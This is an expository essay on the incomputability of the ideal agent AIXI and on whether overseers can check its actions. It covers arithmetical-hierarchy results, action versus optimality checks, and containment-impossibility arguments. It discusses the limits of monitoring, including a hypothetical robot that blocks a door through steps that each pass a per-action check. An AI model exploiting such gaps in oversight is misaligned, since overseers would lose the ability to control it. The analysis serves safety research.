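# Does AIXI's incomputability matter for safety? Finite action sets and the checking of an optimal agent's outputs

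## AIXI, computability and the objection

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an ideal reinforcement-learning agent, which starts with no knowledge of its surroundings, learns from experience, and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter developed the theory in a series of papers that led to a 2005 book. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) presents AIXI as a sound and complete mathematical model of a superintelligent agent. Nobody can build AIXI, because no computer program can carry out the calculation that defines it.

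The definition is still useful, because researchers who want to prove things about very capable AI need an exact object to prove them about, and few exist. AIXI Labs, an AI safety organisation, models both risks and safeguards on variants of AIXI, and hopes to apply the safeguards to agents that run on language models. People disagree about whether real AI systems approach AIXI as they improve. The organisation's founders believe that reinforcement-learning agents with long horizons do, though they grant that the claim needs a more rigorous argument. One reader of their announcement found it plausible that theorists could define a sequence of agents converging on something like AIXI, but saw little reason to expect the same of systems that developers train in practice.

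No computer can run AIXI, which raises an objection to safety arguments about it. A monitor is a computer program, or a person using programs. If no program can compute AIXI's actions, perhaps no monitor can check them either.

### The agent and its formula

The agent and its environment take turns. At each time step $t$, the agent chooses an action $a_t$ from a set $\mathcal{A}$ and receives a percept $e_t$ from a set $\mathcal{E}$. A percept consists of an observation $o_t$ and a reward $r_t$, which is a number. A warehouse robot, for example, might choose among forward, left, right and wait, observe a camera image of fixed resolution, and receive a reward of 1 whenever a parcel reaches its shelf and 0 otherwise. The history is the record of all actions and percepts so far. A policy is a function that assigns an action to every possible history. It is like a lookup table with a row for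 each history, and it has infinitely many rows because histories can grow to any length.

Leike (2016) points out in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* that most work on reinforcement learning assumes the next percept depends only on the latest percept and action. AIXI doesn't make that assumption. What happens now may depend on a door code that the robot's camera recorded ten thousand steps ago, so the agent has to choose its actions based on the whole history.

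It also needs a rule for how much later rewards count. A discount function gives the reward at step $t$ a weight $\gamma_t$, and the weights must have a finite sum. If $\gamma_t = 0.99^t$, a reward a hundred steps away counts about 37 per cent as much as the same reward now. The simplest choice is a fixed lifetime $m$, which gives every reward up to step $m$ weight 1 and every later reward weight 0. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, treat both cases. They assume throughout that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that $\mathcal{A}$ and $\mathcal{E}$ are finite sets.

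What remains is the environment, which AIXI does not know. An environment $\nu$ is a rule that gives a probability $\nu(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t})$ to the percepts $e_1, \dots, e_t$ if the agent performs the actions $a_1, \dots, a_t$. AIXI takes into account a very large class $\mathcal{M}$ of such rules: all those whose probabilities some program can approximate from below. Every environment that a computer could simulate is in the class. So are some in which the simulating program hangs midway and sends no further percept, and for this reason the probabilities in an environment may add up to less than one. AIXI's beliefs are a weighted sum over the whole class, the universal mixture:

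$$\xi(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t}) = \sum_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}} w_\nu \, \nu(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t})$$

The weights $w_\nu$ are positive and sum to at most 1, and environments with shorter programs get larger weights. Program length depends on the programming language, so the definition fixes a universal reference machine on which the programs run. Leike showed that a bad choice of machine can make AIXI misbehave drastically.

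The mixture adapts Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction to an agent that acts. For pure prediction, if a computable probability distribution generates the data and a predictor who knew the distribution would make $n$ errors in total, Solomonoff's method is guaranteed to make at most $n + O(\sqrt{n})$ errors.

With a fixed lifetime $m$, AIXI's choice at step $t$ is

$$a_t := \arg\max_{a_t \in \mathcal{A}} \sum_{e_t \in \mathcal{E}} \; \max_{a_{t+1} \in \mathcal{A}} \sum_{e_{t+1} \in \mathcal{E}} \cdots \max_{a_m \in \mathcal{A}} \sum_{e_m \in \mathcal{E}} \left( r_t + \dots + r_m \right) \, \xi(e_{1:m} \,\|\, a_{1:m})$$

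In words, AIXI takes the action with the highest total. To calculate the total for each candidate action, it considers every percept that might come back, the best next action after each one, every percept that might follow that action, and so on to step $m$. It adds up the rewards along each complete future, multiplies that sum by the probability that the mixture gives to that future together with the history so far, and sums the results. This is called expectimax because it takes a maximum wherever the agent chooses and a probability-weighted sum wherever the environment responds. (Strictly, an expectation would require dividing by the probability of the history so far, but that number is the same for every candidate action, so it cannot change which one has the highest total.) *Using theoretical models to plan for AI safety* compares this to an idealised chess computer that plays perfectly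 by working through the consequences of all possible moves.

A toy case shows both learning and planning. Suppose the mixture contains only two environments, and the agent has two actions and two time steps. In environment one, with weight 1/2, "left" always earns 1 and "right" earns 0. In environment two, with weight 1/4, the rewards are reversed. If the agent starts with "left" in environment one, it earns 1, learns which environment it is in, and earns 1 again, which contributes 1/2 × 2 = 1. In environment two it earns 0, switches, and earns 1, which contributes 1/4. The total is 1.25. Starting with "right" gives 1/4 × 2 + 1/2 × 1 = 1. So the agent goes left, then chooses its second action based on the first reward. The formula needs no separate part for learning, because once a percept contradicts an environment, that environment contributes nothing to later calculations.

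The real AIXI does the same with infinitely many environments. If the discount weights never fall to zero, it also plans infinitely far ahead. The formula then multiplies each reward by its weight and takes the limit as $m$ grows. If two actions tie for the best total, the definition allows either, so "AIXI" is strictly a family of policies that differ only in how they break ties.

### Degrees of incomputability

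To say that AIXI is incomputable leaves a good deal open, because incomputable problems differ in how far out of reach they are.

A function is computable if a single program halts with the right answer on every input. For example, checking whether a number is prime is computable. The halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program ever stops, is not computable. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can solve it correctly for all programs.

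The halting problem does allow a one-sided approach. If a program scores 1 for halting and 0 for running forever, we can estimate its score by running it and reporting 0 until it halts, then 1. The estimate never falls and is eventually correct, but after a billion steps of reporting 0, we may still not know whether it will change. A function is lower semicomputable if a program can approximate it in this way, with estimates that never fall and that converge to the true value. The universal mixture is lower semicomputable because a program can simulate the candidate environments in parallel and add their weighted probabilities as they emerge. The total rises towards the true value without any indication of how far it still has to go.

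For a limit computable function, the estimates can move both up and down, as long as they converge. For example, a procedure can run two programs to determine whether exactly one of them halts. Its answer starts as "no", changes to "yes" if one program halts, and returns to "no" if the other halts too. The answer changes at most twice, but until the second change, the procedure gives no sign that its answer is final. Leike and Hutter compare such a procedure to an anytime algorithm, which a user can interrupt at any moment for a preliminary answer. The answer will be close to correct after a long enough run, but the user does not know how long that run must be.

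A halting oracle is an imaginary device that can determine whether any given program halts. Suppose a program searches for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and stops when it finds one. Asking the oracle once whether this program halts would settle Goldbach's conjecture, which has been open since the eighteenth century. Ordinary machines can approximate any limit computable function, but approximating functions beyond that class requires some form of oracle.

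The arithmetical hierarchy puts these distinctions on a scale. It sorts yes-or-no problems by the alternating "there is" and "for every" clauses over numbers needed to state them. A program must be able to check the condition that follows these clauses.

| Level | Form of the definition | Example, for a given program |
|---|---|---|
| $\Sigma_1$ | there is a $j$ such that … | Does it halt? (There is a step at which it has stopped.) |
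| $\Pi_1$ | for every $j$ … | Does it run forever? |
| $\Sigma_2$ | there is a $j$ such that for every $k$ … | Does it halt on only finitely many inputs? |
| $\Pi_2$ | for every $j$ there is a $k$ such that … | Does it halt on every input? |

Higher levels add more clauses. A problem belongs to $\Delta_n$ if it has both a $\Sigma_n$ and a $\Pi_n$ definition. $\Delta_1$ contains exactly the computable problems and $\Delta_2$ the limit computable ones. Emil Post proved that each step up the scale corresponds to a stronger oracle. A machine with a halting oracle can confirm the "yes" answers of a $\Sigma_2$ problem, a machine with an oracle for $\Sigma_2$ can confirm those of a $\Sigma_3$ problem, and so on.

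Leike and Hutter argue that a definition of a perfect agent should be limit computable, because a less computable definition would be useless as a guide to practical research. They prove that standard AIXI is not limit computable, although versions that choose nearly optimal actions can be.

### The objection and the reply

The objection to using AIXI in safety work circulates mostly in informal discussion and has no canonical statement. A strong version would go like this. AIXI is incomputable, and in its standard form no computation even approximates it in the limit. Any possible overseer, whether a person, a monitoring program or another AI system, can compute only what a program can. Monitoring an agent means knowing what it will do and why. An overseer that could do this for AIXI after every history would give us a program for computing AIXI's policy, and no such program exists. So no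 overseer can monitor AIXI, and proposals to keep an AIXI-like agent safe by watching it are hopeless.

Inspecting the agent's internals would not obviously help. The essay *The AIXI perspective on AI safety* argues that even a reader with full access to AIXI's beliefs could not reliably interpret them. The beliefs consist of programs, and Rice's theorem rules out any general procedure for deciding what an arbitrary program's output will be like. No algorithm can always tell whether two different programs describe the same environment.

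A proof that relies on AIXI is not contradictory just because AIXI is incomputable. A more extreme version of the objection is that any such proof contains a contradiction, the same one as in Gödel's incompleteness theorem. But mathematicians routinely prove theorems about incomputable functions, and Leike and Hutter's classification is a set of theorems about AIXI. The usual proof that AIXI is incomputable uses diagonalisation, as Gödel's proof does, but this is no evidence that AIXI's definition contradicts itself.

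The closest published argument to the objection is in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), where Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues draw lessons for containment from computability theory. Their argument does not depend on AIXI being incomputable. According to *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, they argue that it is mathematically impossible to ensure that a sufficiently complex AI never performs an unsafe action. CSER replies that this argument does not rule out practical work on the foundations of safety.

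Impossibility results in computability theory commonly concern a checker that must give the right verdict on every program. The objection about AIXI concerns a single agent whose definition is known but which is not itself a program, so those results do not establish the objection. AIXI's incomputability does not establish it either, unless one also assumes that monitoring an agent requires knowing what it will do.

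The reply disputes that premise. At each step AIXI outputs one member of the finite set $\mathcal{A}$, so an overseer doesn't need to follow the calculation behind the choice. Before the choice arrives, the overseer can judge every member of $\mathcal{A}$ in light of the history and allow only those it approves. For the warehouse robot, that means four verdicts per step. If AIXI then outputs "left", the overseer has already judged that action, even though the process that selected it is incomputable.

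The reply concerns AIXI itself rather than a version with restricted outputs, since a finite action set is part of the standard setting. Leike and Hutter assume it at the outset. Together with finitely many percepts, bounded rewards and a discount function with a finite sum, it guarantees that an optimal policy exists. But the agent they prove incomputable already has finitely many actions, so having few actions cannot by itself make AIXI computable. Although the agent chooses from a finite set at each step, its policy must respond to infinitely many possible histories.

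### Three things an overseer might do

Both sides talk of "monitoring" or "checking" AIXI, and the words cover at least three tasks: checking whether an action is allowed, judging whether it is the best one available, and working out what the agent plans to do later. Someone overseeing AIXI is in a similar position to a chess arbiter, who can rule on whether a grandmaster's move is legal but may have no idea whether it was the best move or what the grandmaster plans to do over the next twenty.

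The action check corresponds to the ruling on legality. An evaluator is a computable procedure that takes the history and a candidate action and decides whether the action meets a standard set in advance. For the robot, the standard might forbid moving forward while the camera image shows an obstacle within a metre. This standard does not refer to AIXI, and the evaluator would apply it in the same way to a toy car. The difficulty of the check depends entirely on the standard. Checking an action against a list of permitted commands is trivial, but checking that it will never contribute to anyone's injury requires knowledge of the world that such a list does not contain.

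In the optimality check, the evaluator must decide whether AIXI would choose the candidate action after this history or, if several actions tie for best, whether the candidate is among them. The evaluator judges the action against the full expectimax formula, including the universal mixture. An overseer could have good reason to want this check. Suppose someone has proved that AIXI, or a cautious variant of it, behaves acceptably in some class of environments. The overseer can rely on that proof only if they know that the actions they receive come from that agent, and not from a faulty approximation or from someone who has tampered with the output channel.

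For the strategy forecast, the overseer has to predict what AIXI will do over many future steps, including how it would respond to percepts that may never arrive. Suppose a robot spends a thousand steps stacking parcels in front of the only door, and every movement is clear of obstacles and on the list of permitted commands. The action check with the one-metre standard judges each action separately, so it approves every step, whereas a forecast would have shown that the robot was going to block the door.

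Success at one of these tasks need not carry over to the others. A complete forecast includes AIXI's next action, so it would settle the optimality check for that action, but it would not show whether the action is acceptable. An evaluator could correctly vet every action against its standard without being able to predict which approved action AIXI will take or explain why. The premise that monitoring means knowing what the agent will do fits the forecast and, within a single step, the optimality check. It does not fit the action check, which is the only one of the three tasks that the reply describes.

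## How uncomputable AIXI is

AIXI lies low in the arithmetical hierarchy. Leike and Hutter prove that its policy belongs to $\Delta_3$ or $\Delta_4$, depending on how the definition adds up future rewards, and that requiring only nearly optimal actions lowers this by one level. This makes AIXI much closer to ordinary computation than the problem of deciding which statements of arithmetic are true. Alfred Tarski proved in the 1930s that this problem lies outside every level of the hierarchy.

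An ordinary program can solve $\Delta_2$ problems in the limit, but it needs a halting oracle to do the same for $\Delta_3$ problems and an oracle for $\Sigma_2$ problems to do so for $\Delta_4$ problems. These classes contain yes-or-no problems, and a policy can be turned into one by asking whether it takes a given action after a given history.

| Version of AIXI | Optimal policy | Epsilon-optimal policy |
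|---|---|---|
| Fixed lifetime | $\Delta_3$ | $\Delta_2$ |
| Discounted, recursive value | $\Delta_3$ | $\Delta_2$ |
| Discounted, iterative value | $\Delta_4$ | $\Delta_3$ |

The value of a policy is the reward the agent can expect from following it, scaled so that the highest possible value is 1. An $\varepsilon$-optimal policy comes within a small fixed amount $\varepsilon$ of the best possible value after every history. The recursive and iterative definitions of value disagree only if the environment can end.

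In the first row, the lifetime $m$ is an input. For any single lifetime, the agent can encounter only finitely many histories, so some program contains a finite table of all the right actions, although nobody knows which program. The bound therefore applies to a single procedure that works for every lifetime.

A longer journal version, Leike and Hutter (2017), *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, repairs a problem in the proof for the iterative value and arrives at the same levels. It makes the recursive value the main definition, which allows it to treat fixed lifetimes and discounting together. (Readers who compare the two papers should know that the letters $V$ and $W$ swap meanings between them.)

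### How the levels arise

A program can approximate AIXI's universal mixture from below. AIXI also needs the probability of a percept given the history so far, which is the ratio of two of the mixture's probabilities. Suppose a program's current estimate is 0.20 for the history and 0.10 for the history followed by a reward of 1. The estimated chance of the reward is then 0.5. If more simulation raises the two estimates to 0.40 and 0.12, the estimated chance drops to 0.3, and it may later rise again. Both estimates converge, so their ratio does too, which makes conditional probabilities limit computable. In general they are not lower semicomputable, meaning that no program can approximate them from below, as Leike and Hutter (2015) prove in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*.

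Skipping the division, as the expectimax formula does, would not help much. The agent would still have to compare two rising totals, and which one is larger can change repeatedly.

With a fixed lifetime, computing the value of an action takes finitely many further steps. If the robot has four actions, ten possible percepts and three time steps left, there are $40^3 = 64{,}000$ possible futures. The sum or maximum of finitely many limit computable numbers is also limit computable. Discounting over an infinite future need not raise the level of incomputability. Rewards are never negative, so if the agent counts each reward as it arrives, looking further ahead can only add to the total, and a program can still approximate the total from below.

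AIXI must then choose the action with the higher value. Suppose "left" is worth 0.71 and "right" is worth 0.70. A program can keep naming whichever action has the higher estimate. Its answer may change many times, but it settles on "left" once both estimates stay within 0.004 of the true values. If both actions are worth exactly 0.70, the answer may keep changing forever. Either action would be optimal, but the program cannot recognise the tie, because it cannot distinguish equal values from values whose difference is too small to have shown up yet.

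With a halting oracle, a machine can calculate both values to any desired accuracy. It can then assume a tie, take the action the tie-breaking rule prefers, and change its answer if a difference appears. Its guesses eventually settle, so the optimal policy is in $\Delta_3$. The extra level is needed because the oracle alone does not let the machine always recognise ties.

Leike and Hutter construct an environment in which this difficulty is unavoidable. In a slightly simplified version, the agent sees a number that identifies a program. The environment then draws a number $i$ that the agent can't see, which is 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, and so on. "Right" earns 1 at every later step. "Left" earns the same if the program halts on input $i$, and nothing if it doesn't. If the program halts on every input, the two actions tie. If it fails to halt only on input 20, "left"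 is worth about a millionth less than "right". An agent that prefers "left" in ties will therefore go left exactly when the program halts on every input, and whether a program does so is a $\Pi_2$ question.

An $\varepsilon$-optimal agent can ignore a difference of a millionth between the values of two actions. For example, a program can keep its current action until another action's estimated value is at least 0.01 higher. Once the estimates have nearly converged, every switch is to an action that is actually better, so the program switches only finitely many times and ends up with an action at most 0.01 worse than the best one. Small losses could add up over many steps, but the margin can shrink over time. Leike and Hutter note that $\varepsilon$ may fall to zero at any computable rate while the agent remains limit computable. Someone watching the program would still never know whether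 its current action was final.

Planning far ahead does not cause this difficulty. If an agent knows its environment, and the environment is certain to continue forever, an ordinary program can compute an epsilon-optimal policy. With the discount $\gamma_t = 0.99^t$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, for example, rewards more than 528 steps away carry less than half a per cent of the total weight, so the program can ignore them and search a tree that is enormous but finite.

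A program can estimate the environment's probabilities as closely as needed in this case, because they add up to one. If there are two possible percepts and the first has a probability of at least 0.3, then the second has a probability of at most 0.7. Lower estimates for all the percepts therefore give upper estimates as well, and the program can stop when the two are close enough. But AIXI's mixture includes environments whose programs may hang. The percepts' probabilities may then add up to less than one, so the lower and upper estimates may never get close enough. A program that simulates such an environment cannot distinguish a slow percept from one that will never come.

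### Environments that end

Removing the environments that hang requires knowing which programs never hang. A program never hangs if for every step there is a later step at which it produces more output, and checking this is another $\Pi_2$ question. Leike and Hutter study a version of Solomonoff's predictor that keeps only the programs that run forever. With a suitable reference machine, the resulting mixture is not even limit computable.

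The original definition of discounted AIXI runs into the same difficulty through the way it adds up rewards. For a fixed sequence of actions from the first step on, and leaving out a constant factor, the iterative value in an environment $\nu$ is

$$\lim_{m \to \infty} \sum_{e_{1:m}} \nu(e_{1:m} \,\|\, a_{1:m}) \, (\gamma_1 r_1 + \dots + \gamma_m r_m)$$

and the recursive value is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \sum_{e_{1:k}} \nu(e_{1:k} \,\|\, a_{1:k}) \, \gamma_k r_k$$

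The recursive value multiplies each reward by the probability that the agent receives it. The iterative value multiplies the whole sum of rewards up to step $m$ by the probability of a future that lasts until step $m$. In the limit as $m$ grows, the iterative value counts only futures that go on forever.

Leike and Hutter show how the recursive and iterative values differ with an environment that offers two actions. Action $\alpha$ earns a reward of 1, and then the environment ends. Action $\beta$ earns a small reward, say 0.01, and the environment continues forever with no further reward. If the first step has weight 1, the recursive values are 1 and 0.01, so an agent that uses them takes $\alpha$. For the iterative value of $\alpha$, the sum is 1 when $m = 1$ but 0 for every larger $m$, because no future that starts with $\alpha$ lasts longer than one step. For $\beta$ the sum is always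 0.01. The iterative agent therefore takes $\beta$ and gives up a reward a hundred times larger, even though the definition was meant to make it maximise expected reward.

The iterative form is a natural adaptation of search methods for games like chess, and it causes no problem if every future is sure to continue. The fixed-lifetime formula for AIXI also has this form. If an environment stops sending percepts just before step $m$, the formula counts none of the earlier rewards. This changes the level of uncomputability under discounting, because the sum can fall as $m$ grows and a program can no longer approximate it from below. The level stays the same with a fixed lifetime, because there is no limit to take.

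Another construction shows how much harder the iterative agent's task is. One action earns a reward of 1/2 forever. If the agent takes the other action, the environment runs a given program on input 1, then input 2, and so on, and sends a reward of 1 each time the program halts. If the program ever fails to halt, no more percepts arrive. The iterative agent ignores any rewards it would earn before percepts stop, so it takes the second action exactly when the program halts on every input. Whether the program does so is a $\Pi_2$ question. If the reference machine gives this environment a large enough weight, even an epsilon-optimal iterative agent has to answer that question correctly, so no ordinary program can approach its choices in the limit.

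### Why no program computes AIXI

An upper bound of $\Delta_3$ would also hold for a computable agent, since each level of the hierarchy contains the ones below it. Leike and Hutter prove by contradiction that AIXI is not computable.

Suppose that some program computes AIXI's policy. We can use it to build an environment $\mu$, which runs the program on the history so far at every step to compute AIXI's next action. The reward is 0 as long as the agent takes that action. The first time the agent does anything else, the reward becomes 1 and stays there forever. The program always halts, so $\mu$ is computable. AIXI's class contains every computable environment, so $\mu$ has some positive weight $w_\mu$ in the mixture, say one in a million.

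In $\mu$, AIXI always does what the program predicts, so it earns nothing. A theorem in Hutter's 2005 book guarantees that AIXI's estimate of what its own policy will earn converges to the true value, which here is 0. So at some step AIXI expects to earn less than a millionth from the policy it considers best.

But if $\mu$ is the true environment, deviating would earn the maximum value of 1. Everything AIXI has observed fits $\mu$ perfectly, so the probability it assigns to $\mu$ has not fallen below one in a million. This makes deviating worth at least a millionth, which is more than AIXI expects from its best policy. In symbols, for a long enough history $h$,

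$$w_\mu > V^*_\xi(h) \geq w_\mu$$

where $V^*_\xi(h)$ is the value of the best policy under the mixture. No number can satisfy this, so the program that we assumed does not exist. Without it, nobody can build $\mu$, and the contradiction does not arise.

The argument works for every reference machine, and for fixed lifetimes as well as discounting. It does not extend to nearly optimal agents, because it guarantees a gain of only $w_\mu$ from deviating. If $w_\mu$ is a millionth, an agent that only has to be within $\varepsilon = 0.01$ of optimal can forgo that gain.

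### A choice that solves the halting problem

Leike and Hutter show that nearly optimal agents can be incomputable too. They construct an environment where the agent loses a large part of its value if it chooses wrongly, and where making the right choice requires knowing whether a given program halts.

The agent has two actions, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The new environment $\nu$ starts out as an exact copy of an ordinary universal mixture $\xi$. It changes when the observations so far consist of a row of ones and then a zero. The length of the row encodes a number $n$, which picks out a program from a fixed list. If the agent now takes $\alpha$, it earns 1/2 at every later step. If it takes $\beta$, the environment starts program $n$ and sends nothing until the program halts. After that, it sends a reward of 1 at every step. If the program never halts, the agent waits forever and earns nothing.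 (The waiting takes place inside the simulation and does not use up any of the agent's time steps.)

Next, we combine the new environment with the old mixture:

$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu + \tfrac{1}{8}\,\xi$$

This still gives a positive weight to every environment in the class, so it is a universal mixture in its own right, and an AIXI that uses it is a legitimate AIXI. Suppose program $n$ halts. In $\nu$, action $\beta$ is worth 1 and $\alpha$ is worth 1/2. We don't know what the two actions are worth under $\xi$, but all values lie between 0 and 1, so in the worst case $\alpha$ is worth 1 there and $\beta$ is worth 0. The advantage of $\beta$ is then at least

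$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\right) - \tfrac{1}{8} = \tfrac{1}{8}$$

If program $n$ never halts, $\alpha$ is still worth 1/2 in $\nu$ and $\beta$ is worth 0. The advantage of $\alpha$ is at least

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tfrac{1}{2} - 0\right) - \tfrac{1}{8} = \tfrac{1}{8}$$

Either way, the wrong action loses at least 1/8. For $\varepsilon = 1/9$, an $\varepsilon$-optimal agent must lose less than 1/9, so it cannot take the wrong action. It therefore takes $\beta$ exactly when program $n$ halts. If program $n$ searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture, a single action by this agent would settle the conjecture.

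The weights in this calculation need a small correction. They add up to 5/8, whereas the value after a given history should use probabilities that add up to 1. Since $\nu$ copies $\xi$ until the zero arrives, the history so far has the same probability under both, and the observations do not favour either. Dividing by 5/8 turns the weights into 4/5 and 1/5. The gap becomes at least

$$\tfrac{4}{5} \cdot \tfrac{1}{2} - \tfrac{1}{5} = \tfrac{1}{5}$$

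in both cases, so the conclusion holds with room to spare.

The choice of reference machine matters more, because the argument depends on a machine built so that $\nu$ has a very short program and therefore a very large weight. AIXI's class contains $\nu$ on any machine, but on an ordinary one $\nu$ might have a weight of $2^{-1000}$. The choice between $\alpha$ and $\beta$ would then depend almost entirely on the other environments, and an epsilon-optimal agent could ignore $\nu$. Leike and Hutter leave open whether their lower bound holds for every reference machine.

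Leike and Hutter state in their abstract that AIXI is not limit computable, but they prove this only for the original, iterative definition with discounting and a suitable reference machine. For the recursive definition and for fixed lifetimes, they prove only that AIXI can be as hard as the halting problem. The halting problem is itself limit computable, so this result leaves open whether AIXI is too. They construct one environment with hard-to-recognise ties between actions, but they do not show that AIXI's own mixture produces such ties. If ties occurred after only finitely many histories, a program could store the right action for each of those histories and find the others in the limit, which would make recursive AIXI limit computable. Leike and Hutter list the number of ties for the iterative agent as an open question.

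### Agents with other goals

These results concern an agent that maximises reward. Other agents seek knowledge, for example by choosing the actions they expect to teach them the most about the environment. With a fixed horizon, Leike and Hutter find the same levels for these agents as for recursive AIXI: $\Delta_3$ for optimal policies and $\Delta_2$ for epsilon-optimal ones. With discounting over an infinite future, they can only guarantee $\Delta_4$ and $\Delta_3$, because these measures of knowledge may fall as the agent looks further ahead, while a total of non-negative rewards cannot.

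Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, allow a much wider range of goals by replacing the sum of rewards with a utility function, which assigns a number to an entire history. Some utility functions have no optimal policy. Suppose the agent can press a button once, and pressing it at step $t$ earns $1 - 1/t$. Waiting one more step is always better, but an agent that waits forever earns nothing. To exclude such cases, they require the utility function to be continuous, which means roughly that events in the distant future matter less and less.

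They also have to decide what a history is worth if the environment ends partway through. One interpretation treats the mixture's missing probability as the chance that the agent dies. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument for this, and suggest that the missing probability may only mean that some hypotheses have stopped making predictions. An agent that takes this second view could cautiously assume the worst possible continuation. If rewards are never negative and 0 is a possible reward, the worst continuation is an endless series of zeros, and both interpretations give the recursive value.

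In other cases, treating an ending as death and assuming the worst continuation can lead to different behaviour. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, action 1 earns a reward of 1. Action 2 earns a reward of 2, but half the time the environment ends before the reward arrives. The discount weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Always taking action 1 is worth 1. If an ending means death, always taking action 2 is worth only 2/3. But every reward in this environment is at least 1, so an agent that assumes the worst continuation still expects 1 per step after an ending. For that agent, always taking action 2 is worth 4/3, so it prefers this to always taking action 1.

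Under the second interpretation, the value of the best policy is lower semicomputable if the utility function is continuous, never negative and lower semicomputable. A program can approximate the value from below because, as a history gets longer, fewer continuations remain possible, so the utility of the worst one cannot fall. Under the death interpretation, the value may not be lower semicomputable if rewards can be negative, because a later penalty can reduce the total.

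The result does not make AIXI's choices easier to compute. To choose between two actions, a program still has to compare their values while its estimates of both are rising, and deal with ties. Wyeth and Hutter note that the result does not directly improve on the limit-computable epsilon-optimal agent, whose construction did not need values that a program can approximate from below. The result is more useful for proving that AIXItl, a computable version of AIXI, converges. They leave utility functions from higher levels of the hierarchy to future work.

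Some of the groundwork for this has since appeared in *The arithmetic hierarchy of real functions*, a 2026 post by Wyeth. It presents an introduction, written with Hutter, to the levels of incomputability for functions of real numbers. Calculating a value means adding and multiplying probabilities, which are real numbers. A theorist who knows the level of each operation can check whether an agent built from these operations needs a stronger oracle than the mixture it started from.

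### Does the level matter?

By the standard that Leike and Hutter set for an ideal agent, limit computability, the iterative definition fails and the epsilon-optimal recursive agent passes.

Leike and Hutter also offer a second agent, a limit computable version of Tor Lattimore's BayesExp. AIXI may explore too little to correct a poor choice of initial weights, so BayesExp switches to a period of exploration whenever the expected information gain is large enough. For suitable discount functions, the average gap between BayesExp's value and the best possible value shrinks to zero in every computable environment. Leike and Hutter's version keeps this guarantee and becomes limit computable by using nearly optimal policies in place of the optimal ones.

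Other researchers think the important line is between problems that a program can answer and then halt, and all harder problems. For a limit computable problem, the one unknown number is how many steps the program needs to reach its final answer. One level up, the program needs two large enough numbers, and how large the second must be depends on the first. On this view, going from one unknown number to two matters less than losing the guarantee that the program will halt with an answer. That seems right for an overseer who must approve an action before a robot moves. The overseer cannot wait for the program's guesses to settle, so a limit computable definition of the agent gives them nothing they can rely on in time.

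There is more reason to care about AIXI's level of uncomputability when the aim is to learn about agents in general, because a method that works for an idealised agent may depend on powers that no approximation has. Reflective oracles were a test of this. Such an oracle answers questions about how likely a randomised program is to produce a certain output, even if that program consults the same oracle. It avoids paradoxes by sometimes answering at random. Theorists wanted these oracles to define ideal agents that can reason about other agents as powerful as themselves. At first it was unclear whether any ordinary program could approximate one. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) proves that a limit computable reflective oracle exists, so at least this part of the theory does not depend on powers that cannot be approximated.

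## What a finite set of actions changes

A finite action set gives the overseer a short list of outputs to examine. It doesn't help an evaluator with the optimality check, which means deciding whether a candidate action is the one AIXI would choose. A program that could do this check could also choose AIXI's actions by checking each candidate in turn, and no program can do that.

Suppose a program could always correctly check whether an action is the one AIXI would choose for the warehouse robot. After any history, someone could run it on "forward", "left", "right" and "wait" and output the action that passed. This procedure would compute AIXI's policy. Conversely, a program that computed AIXI's policy could check a candidate action by comparing it with AIXI's choice. Checking an action and choosing one are therefore equally hard. Leike and Hutter proved that no program computes AIXI, so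 no program can perform the optimality check either.

If several actions tie for best, the check may approve more than one, and the procedure can output the first one approved. The resulting policy is still optimal, and the proof that AIXI is incomputable applies to every optimal policy, however it breaks ties.

The robot has only four candidate actions, so a reliable check would find AIXI's choice in at most three attempts, because if the first three actions fail, the fourth must be right. People often expect checking an answer to be easier than finding one, as it is with sudoku. A sudoku may take an hour to solve but only a minute to check, because there are vastly many ways to fill in the grid.

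Accepting nearly optimal actions does not always help. On the reference machine that Leike and Hutter built for their halting-problem result, the wrong action loses at least 1/8 of the maximum value after certain histories. On that machine, a program that always approved at least one action, and only actions within 1/9 of the best, would solve the halting problem.

### Finding the right action by elimination

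A program that does less than a full check might still be useful. A confirming test would halt with "yes" on AIXI's choice and run forever on every other action. A refuting test would halt with "no" on every action that AIXI would not choose and run forever on the one that it would.

A confirming test would be enough to compute AIXI. A program could run the test on all four actions in parallel and output the one the test confirms. A refuting test would also be enough, because the program could wait until the test had refuted three actions and then output the fourth.

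Leike and Hutter prove a general version of this elimination argument as Lemma 6 of *On the Computability of AIXI*: if a policy is $\Sigma_n$ or $\Pi_n$, it is $\Delta_n$. Let $\varphi(h, a)$ be a formula that is true exactly when the policy takes action $a$ after history $h$. They define a second formula:

$$\varphi'(h, a) := \bigwedge_{a' \in \mathcal{A} \setminus \{a\}} \neg \varphi(h, a')$$

The large wedge means "and", so $\varphi'$ is true when every action other than $a$ is wrong. The policy takes exactly one action after each history, so $\varphi$ and $\varphi'$ are true in the same cases. Negating a $\Sigma_n$ formula gives a $\Pi_n$ formula, and vice versa. Joining finitely many formulas of one kind with "and" gives another of that kind. The policy therefore has both a $\Sigma_n$ and a $\Pi_n$ definition, so it is $\Delta_n$. If there is a refuting test, the policy is $\Pi_1$, and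 by the lemma it is also $\Delta_1$, which means it is computable. This is also why all the upper bounds for AIXI's policy are $\Delta$ levels.

With infinitely many actions, a confirming test would still work, because the program could start testing one more action each round and would eventually confirm the right one. Elimination would fail, because there would always be more actions left to refute.

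For example, suppose an action can be any whole number and each history identifies a program. The right action is the number of the step at which the program halts, or 0 if it never halts. We can then refute every wrong action. To test action 17, we run the program for 17 steps and check whether it halts on the last one. To test action 0, we run the program and reject 0 if it ever halts. Yet no program can find the right action in every case, since that would solve the halting problem. If the only actions were 0 to 1,000, we could only ask whether the program halts within 1,000 steps, which we can answer by running it.

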